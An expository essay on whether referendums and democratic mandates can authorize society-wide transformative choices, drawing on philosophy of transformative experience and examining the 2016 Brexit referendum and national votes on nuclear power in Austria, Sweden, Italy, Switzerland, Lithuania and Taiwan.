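# Whether referendums and democratic mandates can authorize society-wide transformative choices

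## What is a transformative collective choice, and what would authorize one?

A referendum is a vote by the whole electorate on a question of policy or constitution. Some referendums are binding, which means that the result has legal force. In Ireland, for example, no amendment to the constitution can take effect until voters approve it. Others are advisory and leave the decision with parliament or the government. Swedish voters rejected a switch to driving on the right by a large majority in an advisory vote in 1955, and Sweden switched anyway in 1967. A party that wins an election on a published programme will usually say that it has a mandate, meaning that its victory authorizes the policies in the programme without a separate vote.

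Countries have held votes on membership of the European Union, new constitutions and the future of nuclear power. Voters may lack the experience to know what living with the result will be like. They may be unable to reverse it without unbearable losses. After some years of living with it, they may also want different things than they did when they voted. Philosophers have studied choices with these features mostly in private life, where the standard example is having a first child.

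### Choices that change the chooser

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) describes a childless person with the health and money to raise a child, who tries to decide whether to have one by reflecting on what parenthood would be like. Paul argues that nobody can choose rationally this way, because having a first child changes both what the parent knows and what the parent values.

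She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what that experience is like and they could not have learned this without having it. Her model is Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour there. When Mary leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. An experience is personally transformative if it profoundly alters a person's sense of who they are, for example by changing what they care about most. Tasting Vegemite for the first time teaches someone something new but rarely changes their life, while having a first child is transformative in both ways for most parents.

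In ordinary reasoning about uncertain choices, we take the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a $100 bet on a football team with an even chance of winning, where a win pays $105. The expected value in dollars is 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = 2.50. Not betting has an expected value of zero, so the bet is slightly better. The calculation needs a probability and a value for each outcome, but Paul's prospective parent cannot assign a value to parenthood. That value depends on what parenthood will be like for her, which she cannot know until she has a child.

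Paul considers several repairs. She accepts that real people estimate, so a rough value would do, but she thinks the would-be parent has no basis even for that. Maximin and maximax are decision rules for people who cannot assign probabilities. Maximin selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and maximax the option whose best outcome is best. Both still require ranking outcomes by value, so they don't help someone who cannot assign those values. Paul also thinks that asking other parents doesn't help, because a description of an experience does not convey what it is like to have it. A guess might turn out right, but the would-be parent would still have had no basis for it. The same problem applies to choosing to stay childless, because that choice also depends on a comparison with the unknown value of having a child.

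Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote about the separate problem of changing values long before Paul did. In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, she argued that decision theory mainly fits medium-sized decisions. In *Big Decisions* (2006) she compared it to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for the very small and the very large. *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"*, an Oxford University Press essay on her work, uses grocery shopping as an example. Planning the week's groceries is a medium decision, well suited to weighing pros and cons. Taking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes is a small decision because there is nothing to weigh. Making a big decision, which Ullmann-Margalit called "opting", irreversibly changes the beliefs and desires a person would use to weigh the options.

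Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. Whether he opted well depends on whether one asks the man he was before the child or the man he became. Ullmann-Margalit leaves the question open, asking, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" Her practical advice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, was to be reasonable where one cannot be rational. For example, a couple might live together before marrying, which makes the change less abrupt and easier to reverse.

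Paul's conclusion is narrower than it first sounds. In *We Can Make Rational Decisions to Have a Child*, the political philosopher Meena Krishnamurthy quotes an online reply in which Paul accepted that people can decide rationally if they entirely set aside what parenthood will be like for them. Paul claims that prospective parents do not usually decide this way. Voters might set aside what the outcome will be like for them, and much of the political discussion depends on whether they do.

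### From autocracy to democracy

Krishnamurthy applied the argument to politics in July 2013, when Paul's paper was circulating ahead of publication. She wrote two blog posts on the same day. The first, *The role of what it is like experiences in morality and rationality* (2013), dealt with parenthood. The second, *Can We Make Rational Decisions to Transition to Justice?* (2013), imagined citizens moving from autocracy to democracy. One could argue that life in a democracy is unlike anything these people have experienced. If so, they cannot project from their past what it will be like, so they cannot know whether they will value it, and their decision to become a democracy is not rational.

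Krishnamurthy does not accept this conclusion, and most readers will share her reluctance. The argument would not help the autocrat anyway, because a decision to keep things as they are fails by the same standard, just as a decision to remain childless does. She offers three ways to avoid the conclusion.

Citizens of an autocracy may already have made decisions democratically on a small scale, within their families, with neighbours or in a community group. Krishnamurthy suggests that if they valued that, they have an approximate idea of whether they will value democracy, which may be all they need. Her companion post compares them to a Mary who grew up in a pink room and so would know something about seeing red. The two experiences differ, but if only an identical experience counted, nobody could know whether they would like their next helping of chocolate ice cream, since they have never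 eaten it on that day and in that mood.

That objection seems right against the strictest version of Paul's view, but it is less clear how much it helps the citizens. A family vote involves no parties, no police and no defeated half of a country, and people may come to like or loathe democracy because of those things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul has also answered objections of this type by saying that a person whose earlier experience was close enough had already gone through the transformation. If so, a single vote can be transformative for some citizens and familiar to others, such as those who remember an earlier republic or have lived abroad.

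The second way out is to decide on grounds that do not depend on what the result is like to live with. Krishnamurthy takes from Thomas Christiano the claim that democracy promotes human rights. If people owe it to one another to secure those rights, they can know that a transition to democracy has value before they live through it, and they may judge that this value outweighs the experience, whatever it is like. In a parallel case from her paper on parenthood, one of the last two members of a culture may feel obliged to have children whatever parenthood turns out to be like.

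This reply probably works best for political decisions, since voters often act on what they think is just or owed. But the claim that democracy promotes human rights is partly a forecast, which needs evidence, and a moral reason settles the matter only for voters who accept it.

The third reply is that evidence could come from other countries. Krishnamurthy expects Paul to object that some people elsewhere valued their transition while others did not, and that nobody can tell beforehand which group they will join. She answers that citizens can at least look for countries that started from a similar cultural, social and economic position and see how people there fared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa that supports her. Everyone who looks into a certain box has a good experience, and it seems perfectly rational to look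 even though none of them can say what the experience was like.

It is hard to know who counts as similar. In another example from the same entry, Moss supposes that half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one cannot simply put her own chances at 50%. A country has far fewer precedents to consult than she does, and they differ from it in more ways. It has none for a step that no country has yet taken. Even from a good match, citizens learn how a transition went for a country as a whole, but each of them also wants to know how it will go for someone in their own position.

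Krishnamurthy's case is a change of regime. Allen (2017), in *Transformative experiences in political life*, finds transformative experiences in many other parts of politics, such as running for office and abandoning the party one's family has always supported. In a summary of the paper, Allen also discusses "collective transformative experiences", a term credited to Eric Schliesser, and gives the British vote to leave the European Union as an example. Allen adds there that officials can bring about such an experience without a referendum, as when they make climate policy, and that they go through it themselves. Allen advises citizens to allow politicians more flexibility and to stop treating uncertainty as a personal failing.

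The British example does not quite fit Paul's idea. Allen writes that people had little idea what the process of leaving would be like until they went through it. But much of what they lacked was ordinary information about law and negotiation, rather than knowledge of what an experience is like. The counterpart to personal transformation is a change in the UK's identity in relation to the rest of the world, which could happen without its inhabitants coming to value anything new.

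A stricter usage keeps both of Paul's conditions and applies them to people. A choice is transformative if the chooser cannot know its outcome in advance from experience and if it changes what the chooser values. A collective transformative choice binds a whole society and meets both conditions for its members, though usually more fully for some than for others, because they have lived through different things.

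### Why an electorate is not one large person

In the parenthood example, the person who decides is also the person who changes, but an electorate has no single point of view from which to ask what the result will be like. Each voter can ask only about their own life, and the answers will differ. Democracy may free a journalist, for example, but ruin an officer of the old security police. Combining those answers would require a way to compare them, and a vote count records only how many people preferred each option, not how much each person had at stake.

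Voters also disagree, partly over forecasts that nobody can check beforehand and partly over which values should decide the matter. Someone torn about having a child eventually makes one choice and answers for it largely to herself, but when a divided electorate makes one choice, the people who opposed it have to live with it.

This is a problem for Paul's own solution. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, she proposed that people choose a transformation to discover what the new life is like and who they will become, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Allen recommends the same attitude to citizens. Curiosity may be a good enough reason to emigrate or change careers, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that it looks doubtful when a future child or spouse is involved. A national choice involves many more people, and a majority that votes for a transformation out of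 curiosity imposes it on everyone else.

Akhlaghi, quoted in the same entry, argues that we have a moral duty not to interfere with "the autonomous self-making of others" when they choose transformative experiences. A binding national decision goes beyond interference because it makes such a choice for everyone who cannot leave. A minority with the power to block the change would be in a similar position, and an autocracy also shapes the people who live in it.

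Some people the decision affects do not exist yet. The closest private case is parents deciding whether a deaf child should have a cochlear implant, usually before the age of three. The child will grow into one of two very different people, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that either could show that the other life would have been better. A large political change may also affect who is born at all, since it alters where people live and whom they meet. It is then hard to say that the change harmed someone who would not have existed without it, a puzzle Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Later generations have no vote, and the decision will have helped form the values by which they judge it, so even their approval is questionable evidence in its favour.

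### Consent, authorization and legitimacy

In the ordinary moral sense, only individuals can consent, although politicians sometimes say that a nation consented to a policy by voting for it. Consent is a person's voluntary and informed agreement, and it makes permissible what would otherwise wrong that person. An operation, for example, would normally be an assault if the patient had not agreed to it. Her agreement is valid only if she has the relevant information, is competent to understand and weigh it, and agrees voluntarily, without coercion or deceit.

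Transformative choices make the information condition harder to meet, though less than one might expect. Before an amputation, surgeons tell the patient about the risks, the likely effects and the alternatives, but they do not require her to know what life afterwards is like. So even if Paul is right that someone in this position cannot choose rationally by imagining the result, her consent may still be valid, although she knows what she is consenting to only by description.

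Authorization means giving a body the right to act on behalf of a group, including members who disagreed. When the members of a trade union vote to strike, they authorize its officers to call the strike in everyone's name. By joining the union, those who voted no consented at most to a procedure in which they could be outvoted, not to the strike itself. Most citizens never joined their state in that way.

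Legitimacy is the moral standing that makes a decision permissible to enforce, even if not everyone consented. If taxes are legitimate, they do not need each taxpayer's agreement. Authorization can help make a decision legitimate but does not guarantee it. A parliament authorized to legislate could still vote to strip a minority of its property, and few people would think it permissible to enforce that law.

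If a society needed every member's consent to make a collective transformative choice, no vote with a losing side would be enough. Defenders of referendums and mandates therefore have to argue that something less than unanimous consent is sufficient: a vote can give some body the right to make the change for everyone, and the state may then enforce it on people who don't want it. Who makes the decision depends on the form of the vote. In a binding referendum on a finished text, the electorate decides, whereas after an advisory one, ministers and legislators still have to decide, and they must first work out what the voters authorized, which may be unclear from a yes or no vote.

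## What did the 2016 Brexit referendum authorize?

On 23 June 2016, voters in the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union. The ballot paper offered two answers, "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union". Leave won by 17,410,742 votes to 16,141,241, or 51.9% to 48.1%, according to the BBC's *EU Referendum results*. Turnout was 72.2% in an electorate of 46.5 million, so about 37% of registered voters chose to leave.

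Leave won in England with 53.4% and in Wales with 52.5%, while Remain won in Scotland with 62.0% and in Northern Ireland with 55.8%. Turnout ranged from 73.0% in England to 62.7% in Northern Ireland. England cast about 85% of all valid votes, and its Leave majority decided the result, since Remain won by about 650,000 votes across the other three nations combined.

Anyone who could vote in a parliamentary election could vote in the referendum. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *European Union Referendum Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015) describes this group as British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens over 18 who lived in the UK, and British nationals who had lived abroad for less than fifteen years. Parliament also gave the vote to members of the House of Lords and voters in Gibraltar. Most citizens of other EU countries, such as Poland, had no vote however long they had lived in Britain,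 but Maltese residents could vote because Malta belongs to the Commonwealth.

### An advisory vote

The European Union Referendum Act 2015 required a vote but did not require anyone to act on the result. As the fact-checking charity Full Fact (2016) explained, a UK referendum has legal force only if Parliament provides for it in the Act that sets up the vote. Parliament did so for the 2011 referendum on changing the electoral system, but not for the EU referendum. MPs received a briefing paper that explained this while they were considering the bill. It described the referendum as a way for the electorate to "voice an opinion which then influences the government" (quoted in Connexion France, an English-language newspaper).

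After the vote, ministers wanted to start the withdrawal without asking Parliament. Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union lets a member state give notice that it is leaving, and its membership normally ends within two years. Ministers planned to give this notice under the royal prerogative, a set of powers they exercise on behalf of the Crown, including the power to make and withdraw from treaties. Two private citizens, Gina Miller and Deir Dos Santos, challenged the plan in court.

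In January 2017, the UK Supreme Court ruled by eight justices to three that ministers needed an Act of Parliament before they could give notice that the UK was leaving the EU (*R (on the application of Miller and another) v Secretary of State*, 2017). The majority reasoned that Parliament, through the European Communities Act 1972, had made EU law a source of UK law that overrode ordinary statutes. Leaving would cut off that source and remove rights that people in the UK held under it, and ministers cannot use the prerogative to change domestic law. The majority accepted that the referendum had "great political significance", but held that its legal significance depended on the statute that provided for it, in which Parliament had not specified what should follow from the result.

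Lord Reed, in dissent, argued that the 1972 Act gave effect to EU law only while the treaties applied to the UK, so it did not restrict ministers' power to leave them. Lord Carnwath added that notice of withdrawal only began negotiations, which ministers could not complete without legislation. The court also held that the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no veto, so the Remain majorities in two of those nations had no legal effect of their own.

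The referendum was legally advisory, so Parliament had to decide whether to act on the result. In March 2017 it passed an Act allowing the prime minister, Theresa May, to give notice that the UK would leave the EU, although most MPs had wanted to stay. In *Referendum vs. Institutionalized Deliberation* (2017), the political sociologist Claus Offe argues that MPs had little choice by then, since refusing to follow the result would have been "electoral suicide". The government had also promised before the vote to implement whatever voters decided.

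This gap between law and politics may have affected who could vote. In *Assessing the democratic legitimacy of the 2016 Brexit referendum*, the political scientist Sandra Kröger (2018) cites the philosopher A. C. Grayling's claim that Parliament kept the franchise narrow on the ground that the result would not be binding. If so, MPs treated the vote as advisory when they decided who could take part, but as effectively binding once they knew the result.

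### One answer for several policies

People who voted Leave rejected EU membership without choosing what would replace it. The government and Parliament still had to decide whether to leave with an agreement. A withdrawal agreement would settle the UK's debts to the EU, the rights of EU citizens in the UK and UK citizens in the EU, and the arrangements for the Irish border. Without a deal, the UK would trade with the EU on the basic terms of the World Trade Organization, which allow tariffs.

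The UK could have left the EU and, with an agreement, stayed in the single market, where goods, services, money and workers move freely under common rules. Norway takes part without being an EU member, but it has to adopt the rules without a vote on them, make payments, and let EU citizens live and work there. Someone who had voted Leave to reduce immigration, or to have laws made in Westminster, would have gained little from such an arrangement.

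The customs union is a separate arrangement whose members charge no tariffs on one another's goods and the same tariffs on goods from elsewhere. Turkey has a customs union with the EU for most industrial goods but is outside the single market, while Norway is in the single market but outside the customs union. Canada is in neither but has a free-trade agreement with the EU. Staying in the customs union would have spared British manufacturers much border paperwork, but the UK could not then have set its own tariffs, which it needs to do to make its own trade deals on goods.

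These outcomes are incompatible. The UK could not both keep free movement and end it, or share the EU's tariffs and set its own. The 2015 Act required the government to publish examples of the arrangements that non-members had with the EU, so voters could read about these arrangements before the referendum, but they could not vote for a particular one.

Kröger uses a vote about dinner to explain the difficulty. Suppose that 40% of a group are vegetarian, 30% eat pork but not beef, and 30% eat beef but not pork. If they vote on whether to have meat, 60% will say yes. But 70% of the group will reject whichever meat the cook serves.

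Leave won by only 1,269,501 votes. If about 635,000 Leave voters, or one in 27, would rather have stayed in the EU than left on the terms the government eventually chose, those terms would not have had a majority over staying. This assumes that hardly any Remain voters preferred those terms to membership.

The dinner example may exaggerate the problem, though, because its pork eaters prefer vegetables to beef, whereas many Leave voters probably preferred any form of leaving to staying. If nearly all Leave voters did, a majority preferred every form of leaving to membership, and only the choice among the forms remained. The ballot did not ask about this, so the result does not show whether they did.

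May decided to take the UK out of both the single market and the customs union, and negotiated a withdrawal agreement. MPs rejected it three times between January and March 2019. Meanwhile, they held two rounds of indicative votes, which are non-binding votes used to find out what a parliament would support. MPs could vote for as many options as they liked. The figures below give the votes for and against each option. Those for the first round, as announced that night, come from the UK Parliament's *What's next for Brexit?* (2019), and those for the second come from its *House of Commons holds second round of indicative votes* (2019).

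| Option | 27 March | 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| Leave with no deal | 160–400 | – |
| Temporary trade terms if there is no agreement | 139–422 | – |
| Single market without a customs union | 65–377 | – |
| Single market with a customs arrangement ("Common Market 2.0") | 188–283 | 261–282 |
| Permanent customs union | 264–272 | 273–276 |
| Labour's alternative plan | 237–307 | – |
| Public vote to confirm any deal | 268–295 | 280–292 |
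| Cancel withdrawal to avoid no deal | 184–293 | 191–292 |

Every option lost in the second round. The next morning, Hugo Dixon (2019) calculated in *60% of MPs voted for alternatives to PM's deal last night*, a piece for a pro-EU campaign site, that 367 of the 610 MPs who voted had backed at least one of three options: the public vote, the customs union or Common Market 2.0. Six in ten therefore supported some alternative to May's agreement, but no single alternative had the support of half.

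The indicative votes are weaker evidence about the public. MPs are not a sample of the electorate, and some may have voted against an acceptable second choice to help their first. Many abstained. The Institute for Government's *The winners, losers and ones to watch from the Brexit indicative votes* reports 167 abstentions on Common Market 2.0 in the first round. The customs union motion would have passed on 1 April if two of its opponents had changed sides. But MPs who wanted to follow the referendum result could not tell from it which of these motions to support.

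The deadlock ended in December 2019, when Boris Johnson won a general election with a revised agreement. The UK left the EU on 31 January 2020 and the single market and customs union at the end of that year, although Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods.

Arguably, voters authorized Parliament to end the UK's membership and left the terms to its judgment. On that reading, Norway's arrangement would have honoured the vote as fully as leaving with no deal. Many Leave politicians argued that voters had also chosen to end free movement, because the Leave campaign had promised control of the borders. The ballot supports only the first claim, since people who wanted Norway's terms and people who wanted no deal marked the same box. May's slogan "Brexit means Brexit" left the question open, and Offe complains that it let ministers define the decision afterwards while still presenting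 it as the people's.

### Who could vote and what they knew

Even this narrow authority depends on whether the vote was fair. Kröger judges the referendum by its process, not by whether leaving was a good idea. A fair process gives the losing side a reason to accept the result even if they still think it was wrong. She applies four tests. In her view, the referendum failed on who was allowed to vote and on the clarity of the choice, and could have done better on the information available to voters and the quality of public debate.

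Parliament excluded 2.15 million adult citizens of other EU countries who lived in the UK from the referendum, although EU citizens had been able to vote in Scotland's independence referendum two years earlier. Kröger argues that these residents should have had a vote because they had settled in Britain under treaties the UK had signed, and leaving put at risk the rights that let them stay. She would not give a vote to everyone affected by the decision, because nobody could say where that group ends, or to everyone subject to British law on the day, because that would include tourists.

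Their votes alone would probably not have changed the result. If they had turned out at the national rate, about 91% of them would have had to vote Remain to overturn Leave's lead. Kröger would also have let 16- and 17-year-olds vote, which might have made the result closer. Her objection would stand even if they had voted and lost, because people with that much at stake had a claim to a say.

She finds that the question was clear enough but that the consequences of the answer were not. In a survey for the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, 45% of people said it was difficult to find out what would happen after a Leave vote, and 41% said it was easy.

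Voters had plenty of information, and 62% thought they had enough to make an informed decision, but much of it was unreliable. Johnson and other Leave campaigners suggested that £350 million a week would go to the National Health Service. Remain campaigners forecast economic breakdown using unverified numbers. The Electoral Commission also found that Vote Leave, the main Leave campaign, had exceeded the £7 million legal spending limit. Kröger puts the excess at at least £625,000 and admits that its effect on the result is unknown.

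Public debate was the strongest of the four, but the two sides mostly didn't engage with each other's arguments. Leave campaigners claimed that up to 60% of UK laws came from Brussels, while Remain campaigners put it at about 13%. Both figures came from the same House of Commons Library analysis. The higher one included administrative decisions and rules that had no relevance to the UK, and nobody explained this to the public.

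The political theorist Richard Bellamy, whom Kröger discusses, objects that voters hear half-truths in every general election and have learned to expect them. If a misleading campaign deprived a vote of its authority, few governments would have any. Kröger replies that voters can later remove a government that misled them, but have no later chance to punish the campaigners in a one-off referendum. This seems a good reason to hold referendum campaigns to a higher standard, but less clearly a reason to set aside the result when a campaign falls short, especially when both sides misled people and nobody knows how a better campaign would have ended.

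How much these failings matter also depends on what we mean by democracy. In Verfassungsblog's *Sovereign and misinformed* (2016), published six days after the vote, Paolo Sandro accepted that if democracy is only a set of rules under which the majority decides, the referendum was a success. He preferred a fuller conception, in which people need education and unbiased information before they can really take part in a decision, and he thought many voters had lacked both. He told a reader who challenged him that he would have made the same point if Remain had won 52 to 48. That is consistent, but it implies that a vote to stay would have had no more authority than the vote to leave.

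Offe objects to deciding the question by referendum. Democratic politics normally involves arguing and bargaining as well as voting, he writes, and a yes-or-no referendum leaves little room for either. Voters also may not answer the question on the ballot, and some may have voted Leave to punish politicians in London or Brussels. No one can be held to account for a mistake, because the public made the decision by secret ballot. The losers of an election get another chance within about five years, but a referendum creates "irrevocable facts". Offe also faults Parliament for using none of the available safeguards, such as requiring more than a bare majority.

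He is right that nobody can vote the electorate out of office, but politicians still faced some accountability. David Cameron, who had called the referendum and campaigned to remain, resigned after losing it, and voters have since been able to judge how three further parliaments dealt with Brexit. "Irrevocable" is also too strong. A former member can apply to rejoin the EU, although the UK might not get back its previous terms.

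### Paying for self-government

Many of these critics assume that Leave voters would have chosen differently if they had understood the economics. A defender of the vote can answer that many Leave voters understood the economics well enough but cared more about something else. The University of Sussex's *Breaking down Brexit* describes Remain voters as putting their finances first and Leave voters as putting national integrity and identity first. In *Brexit ten years on*, the economist Jonathan Portes (2026) describes leaving as a trade-off in which the UK gave up economic integration for more control over migration, regulation and trade policy.

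Ece Özlem Atikcan, who studies referendum campaigns at the University of Warwick, made the related argument in June 2026 that the Leave campaign did not need to define the future in concrete terms. Experts had expected economic warnings to persuade voters, but the campaign presented the uncertainty as "a price worth paying" for democratic sovereignty. Her account fits one of Krishnamurthy's replies to Paul, since a voter who thinks a country should make its own laws doesn't need to know what life outside the EU will be like.

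However, Atikcan's explanation of why the campaign worked does not show that voters knew what they would lose by leaving. Offe cites a finding that 40% of people expected the country to be worse off outside the EU as a sign that many Leave voters felt torn. Someone who feels torn and then decides may have weighed the two sides carefully. But if the 40% refers to all voters, many of them must have voted Remain, and most Leave voters expected no loss. The promise of money for hospitals also implied that leaving would pay for itself.

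In April 2016 the Treasury estimated that after fifteen years outside the EU, the UK economy would be smaller than if the country had stayed, by 3.8% with Norway's arrangement, 6.2% with a deal like Canada's and 7.5% on World Trade Organization terms. A month later it forecast that a Leave vote would quickly cause a recession, which did not happen.

The damage seems to have come slowly. *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by the end of 2025 GDP was 6% to 8% lower than it would have been inside the EU, and investment 12% to 13% lower. It also finds that economists' forecasts from the time of the referendum were fairly accurate over the first years but too optimistic over the decade. *Ten years after the Brexit referendum* (2026), from the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, also describes a persistent drag on growth with no sudden shock.

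Nobody can observe how the UK would have performed had it stayed in the EU, so these estimates rely on a substitute. One method Bloom and colleagues used combines other countries to match the UK's performance before the vote. According to the Miami Herald, the mixture is 61% United States, 11% Estonia, 10% Greece and 7% Italy, with smaller shares for others. Julian Jessop of the Institute of Economic Affairs objects that a mixture that matched the UK well before the vote may not do so afterwards, and that American growth has been exceptional since 2020.

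This is a serious objection to the exact figure, but the comparison with other countries is not the only evidence. The same economists also used a survey of British firms, as they explain in a column on the website of RIETI, a Japanese research institute. The Kent Clark Center's *Brexit*, a tenth-anniversary review, warns that Brexit's effects are hard to separate from those of the pandemic and the 2022 energy shock. It compares the new estimate with a figure of about 4%, close to that of the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, and considers either one large.

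So the defence works for a person who believed the Treasury's long-term forecast and voted Leave anyway, because that person had roughly the right idea of the cost. It does not cover Leave voters who thought there would be no cost, and the result does not show how many of them there were.

### Regret and authority

In YouGov's *What do Britons think of Brexit, 10 years since the referendum?*, 57% said the UK had been wrong to vote to leave and 55% wanted to rejoin, though not if the UK had to give up its old opt-outs, such as the one that let it keep the pound.

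Many of the 57% voted Remain, so they have no Leave vote to regret. The electorate has also changed, because many of the oldest voters of 2016 have died and people who were children then can now vote. Offe reports that 73% of voters aged 18 to 24 chose Remain, while older people generally chose Leave. A majority can therefore turn against a decision even if few of the people who made it have changed their minds.

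But even if everyone who voted Leave now regretted it, that would not show that the vote lacked authority in 2016. A patient's regret about an operation does not mean she never consented to it. If the surgeon lied to her about the risks, her consent was defective from the start, even if she is delighted with the result. Likewise, if false claims about hospital funding undermined the referendum, they did so on the day of the vote, whatever people think of Brexit now. Regret may still lead people to look for such a defect.

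If later regret could remove a decision's authority, later approval could presumably supply it. A general who seized power would then turn out to have had the right to do so if people came to like the new regime. Also, if living outside the EU has changed what people want from their country, their opinion of leaving partly reflects that change, whether they now regret leaving or approve of it.

Regret is a much better reason to reconsider a decision than to deny that anyone had the right to make it. A majority that now wants to rejoin can elect a government that will apply to rejoin, or ask for a new referendum. The public seems to prefer a referendum. In YouGov's *If the government decides to rejoin EU, Britons say there should be a referendum*, from autumn 2026, every voting group favoured one.

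## What happened after countries voted on nuclear power?

In 1971 Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gave a lecture on what nuclear power would require of the societies that used it. *Science* published it the next year as "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy". Weinberg had spent his career developing reactors and wanted more of them. He thought they could supply almost unlimited energy with very little pollution, but would require "a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" to which society was not accustomed (quoted in the blog Nuclear Green, 2010). He called this a Faustian bargain, since someone would have to run the reactors without serious mistakes and watch over waste that stays dangerous for many thousands of years.

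Weinberg argued that society had to choose, because engineers could explain the bargain but could not accept it on everyone's behalf. But he doubted that winning a vote would be enough. When voters in several American states rejected limits on nuclear power in 1976, the industry's supporters treated the results as a mandate. In *Outline for an Acceptable Nuclear Future* (1978), Weinberg answered that the margin was two to one, and that an energy system will not survive if a third of the public fears or rejects it. Some German critics went further and argued that no majority may make such a commitment.

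Several countries have since put the matter to a national vote, some of them more than once.

| Vote | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | Allow nuclear power and start the Zwentendorf plant? | 50.5% no |
| Sweden, March 1980 | Which of three plans for a phase-out? (advisory) | 18.9%, 39.1%, 38.7% |
| Italy, November 1987 | Repeal three laws that helped nuclear projects? | 72% to 81% yes |
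| Switzerland, September 1990 | Ban new plants for ten years? | 54.5% yes |
| Lithuania, October 2008 | Keep the Ignalina plant open until a new one is ready? | 91.4% yes, turnout too low |
| Italy, June 2011 | Repeal the law that allowed new plants? | 94% yes |
| Lithuania, October 2012 | Build a new plant? (advisory) | 64.8% no |
| Switzerland, November 2016 | Close reactors after 45 years? | 54.2% no |
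| Switzerland, May 2017 | Accept an energy law that bans new plants? | 58.2% yes |
| Taiwan, November 2018 | Repeal the 2025 deadline for closing all reactors? | 59% yes |
| Taiwan, December 2021 | Finish a half-built plant? | 52.8% no |
| Taiwan, August 2025 | Keep the Maanshan plant running if it is safe? | 74.2% yes, too few yes votes |
| Taiwan, November 2026 | Use nuclear power and end the phase-out policy? | 62% yes |

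### Austria's unused plant

Austria's parliament voted unanimously for a nuclear plant, and construction began at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in 1972. In 1976 the government started a campaign to teach citizens about the benefits and safety of nuclear power. The campaign set off a public argument instead, and large demonstrations followed in 1977. By the time of the referendum the plant was finished, at a cost of about €1.4 billion in today's money. Voters rejected its opening by a margin of 30,068 out of nearly 3.2 million valid votes.

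Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had suggested that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted no to get rid of him. He stayed and won the next election. The result has lasted longer than any other in the table, even though it was close and tied to one politician's future. Parliament banned nuclear power within six weeks, at first for about twenty years. Some politicians tried to lift the ban, but their efforts faded after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and in 1997 parliament voted unanimously to keep Austria free of nuclear power. The ban is now part of the constitution. Its authority today probably owes more to that later agreement than to the referendum's 30,068-vote margin.

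### Three options in Sweden

In 1980 Sweden had six working reactors and six more that were complete or under construction. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania the year before had pushed the main parties into holding a referendum, and parliament put three options on the ballot.

Supporters of Option 1, mainly the conservative Moderate Party, proposed to phase out nuclear power at whatever pace the country's need for electricity allowed, and to use up to twelve reactors in the meantime. Option 2, which the Social Democrats and Liberals backed, had almost the same text, but the back of its ballot paper listed further measures, including public ownership of nuclear plants. The Moderates could not accept public ownership, so the Social Democrats did not have to campaign for the same option as the right. Option 3, which the Centre Party and the Communists supported, would have closed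 the six working reactors within ten years and started no others.

No option on the Swedish ballot would have kept nuclear power indefinitely. About 3% of voters left the ballot blank, and many others who supported nuclear power presumably chose Option 1 as the least bad.

Politicians could then add up the votes in more than one way. Options 1 and 2 together had 58%, a majority for using twelve reactors, twice as many as were running. All three options together had 97%, a near-unanimous vote to end nuclear power.

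Sweden was arguably in a better position after its vote than Britain was after 2016, because Option 2 would probably have beaten each of the other options head-to-head. Most Option 1 voters would surely have preferred it to Option 3, which closed every reactor in ten years, and most Option 3 voters had little reason to prefer private owners under Option 1. But Option 2 set no date, and a phase-out "at whatever pace" is compatible with almost any policy except announcing that reactors will run forever.

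After the referendum, Sweden's parliament itself set 2010 as the deadline for phasing out nuclear power. All twelve reactors were running by 1985. Parliament dropped the deadline in 1997, and the first reactor closed in 1999. In 2009 the government announced an agreement to let companies replace old reactors, which in effect ended the phase-out. Six reactors still produce about 30% of Sweden's electricity. In 2023 parliament changed the country's 2045 target from fully renewable electricity to fully fossil-free electricity, which allows for new reactors.

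Every party in parliament had promised to follow the result. The wording allowed them to double the number of reactors, set a deadline and then abandon it without clearly breaking that promise. The owners also kept their plants, so the long-term outcome looks most like Option 1, which came last. Weinberg's prediction did badly here too, since 39% of Swedish voters wanted all reactors closed within a decade and nuclear power survived anyway.

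### Voting again in Italy and Switzerland

Italians can use a referendum to repeal all or part of a law but not to write a new one, so in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, they voted on specific provisions of existing laws. They removed a government committee's power to choose sites for nuclear plants when regional authorities failed to, ended payments to towns that accepted nuclear or coal plants, and stopped the state electricity company from joining nuclear projects abroad. None of the questions was about closing a reactor, but the government treated the result as a vote against nuclear power and had shut the remaining plants for good by 1990.

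That reading went beyond the wording of the ballot, but it was fair given the campaign, in which both sides argued about nuclear power in general. It held for about two decades, until Silvio Berlusconi's government passed a law to build new reactors. Voters repealed that law in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima disaster, with 94% in favour of repeal on a turnout of about 55%. The 94% overstates the agreement, because the result counted only if half the electorate voted, so people who wanted to keep the law had a reason to stay at home. In September 2026 the Italian Senate approved legislation to return to nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News (2026), which the industry's trade association publishes.

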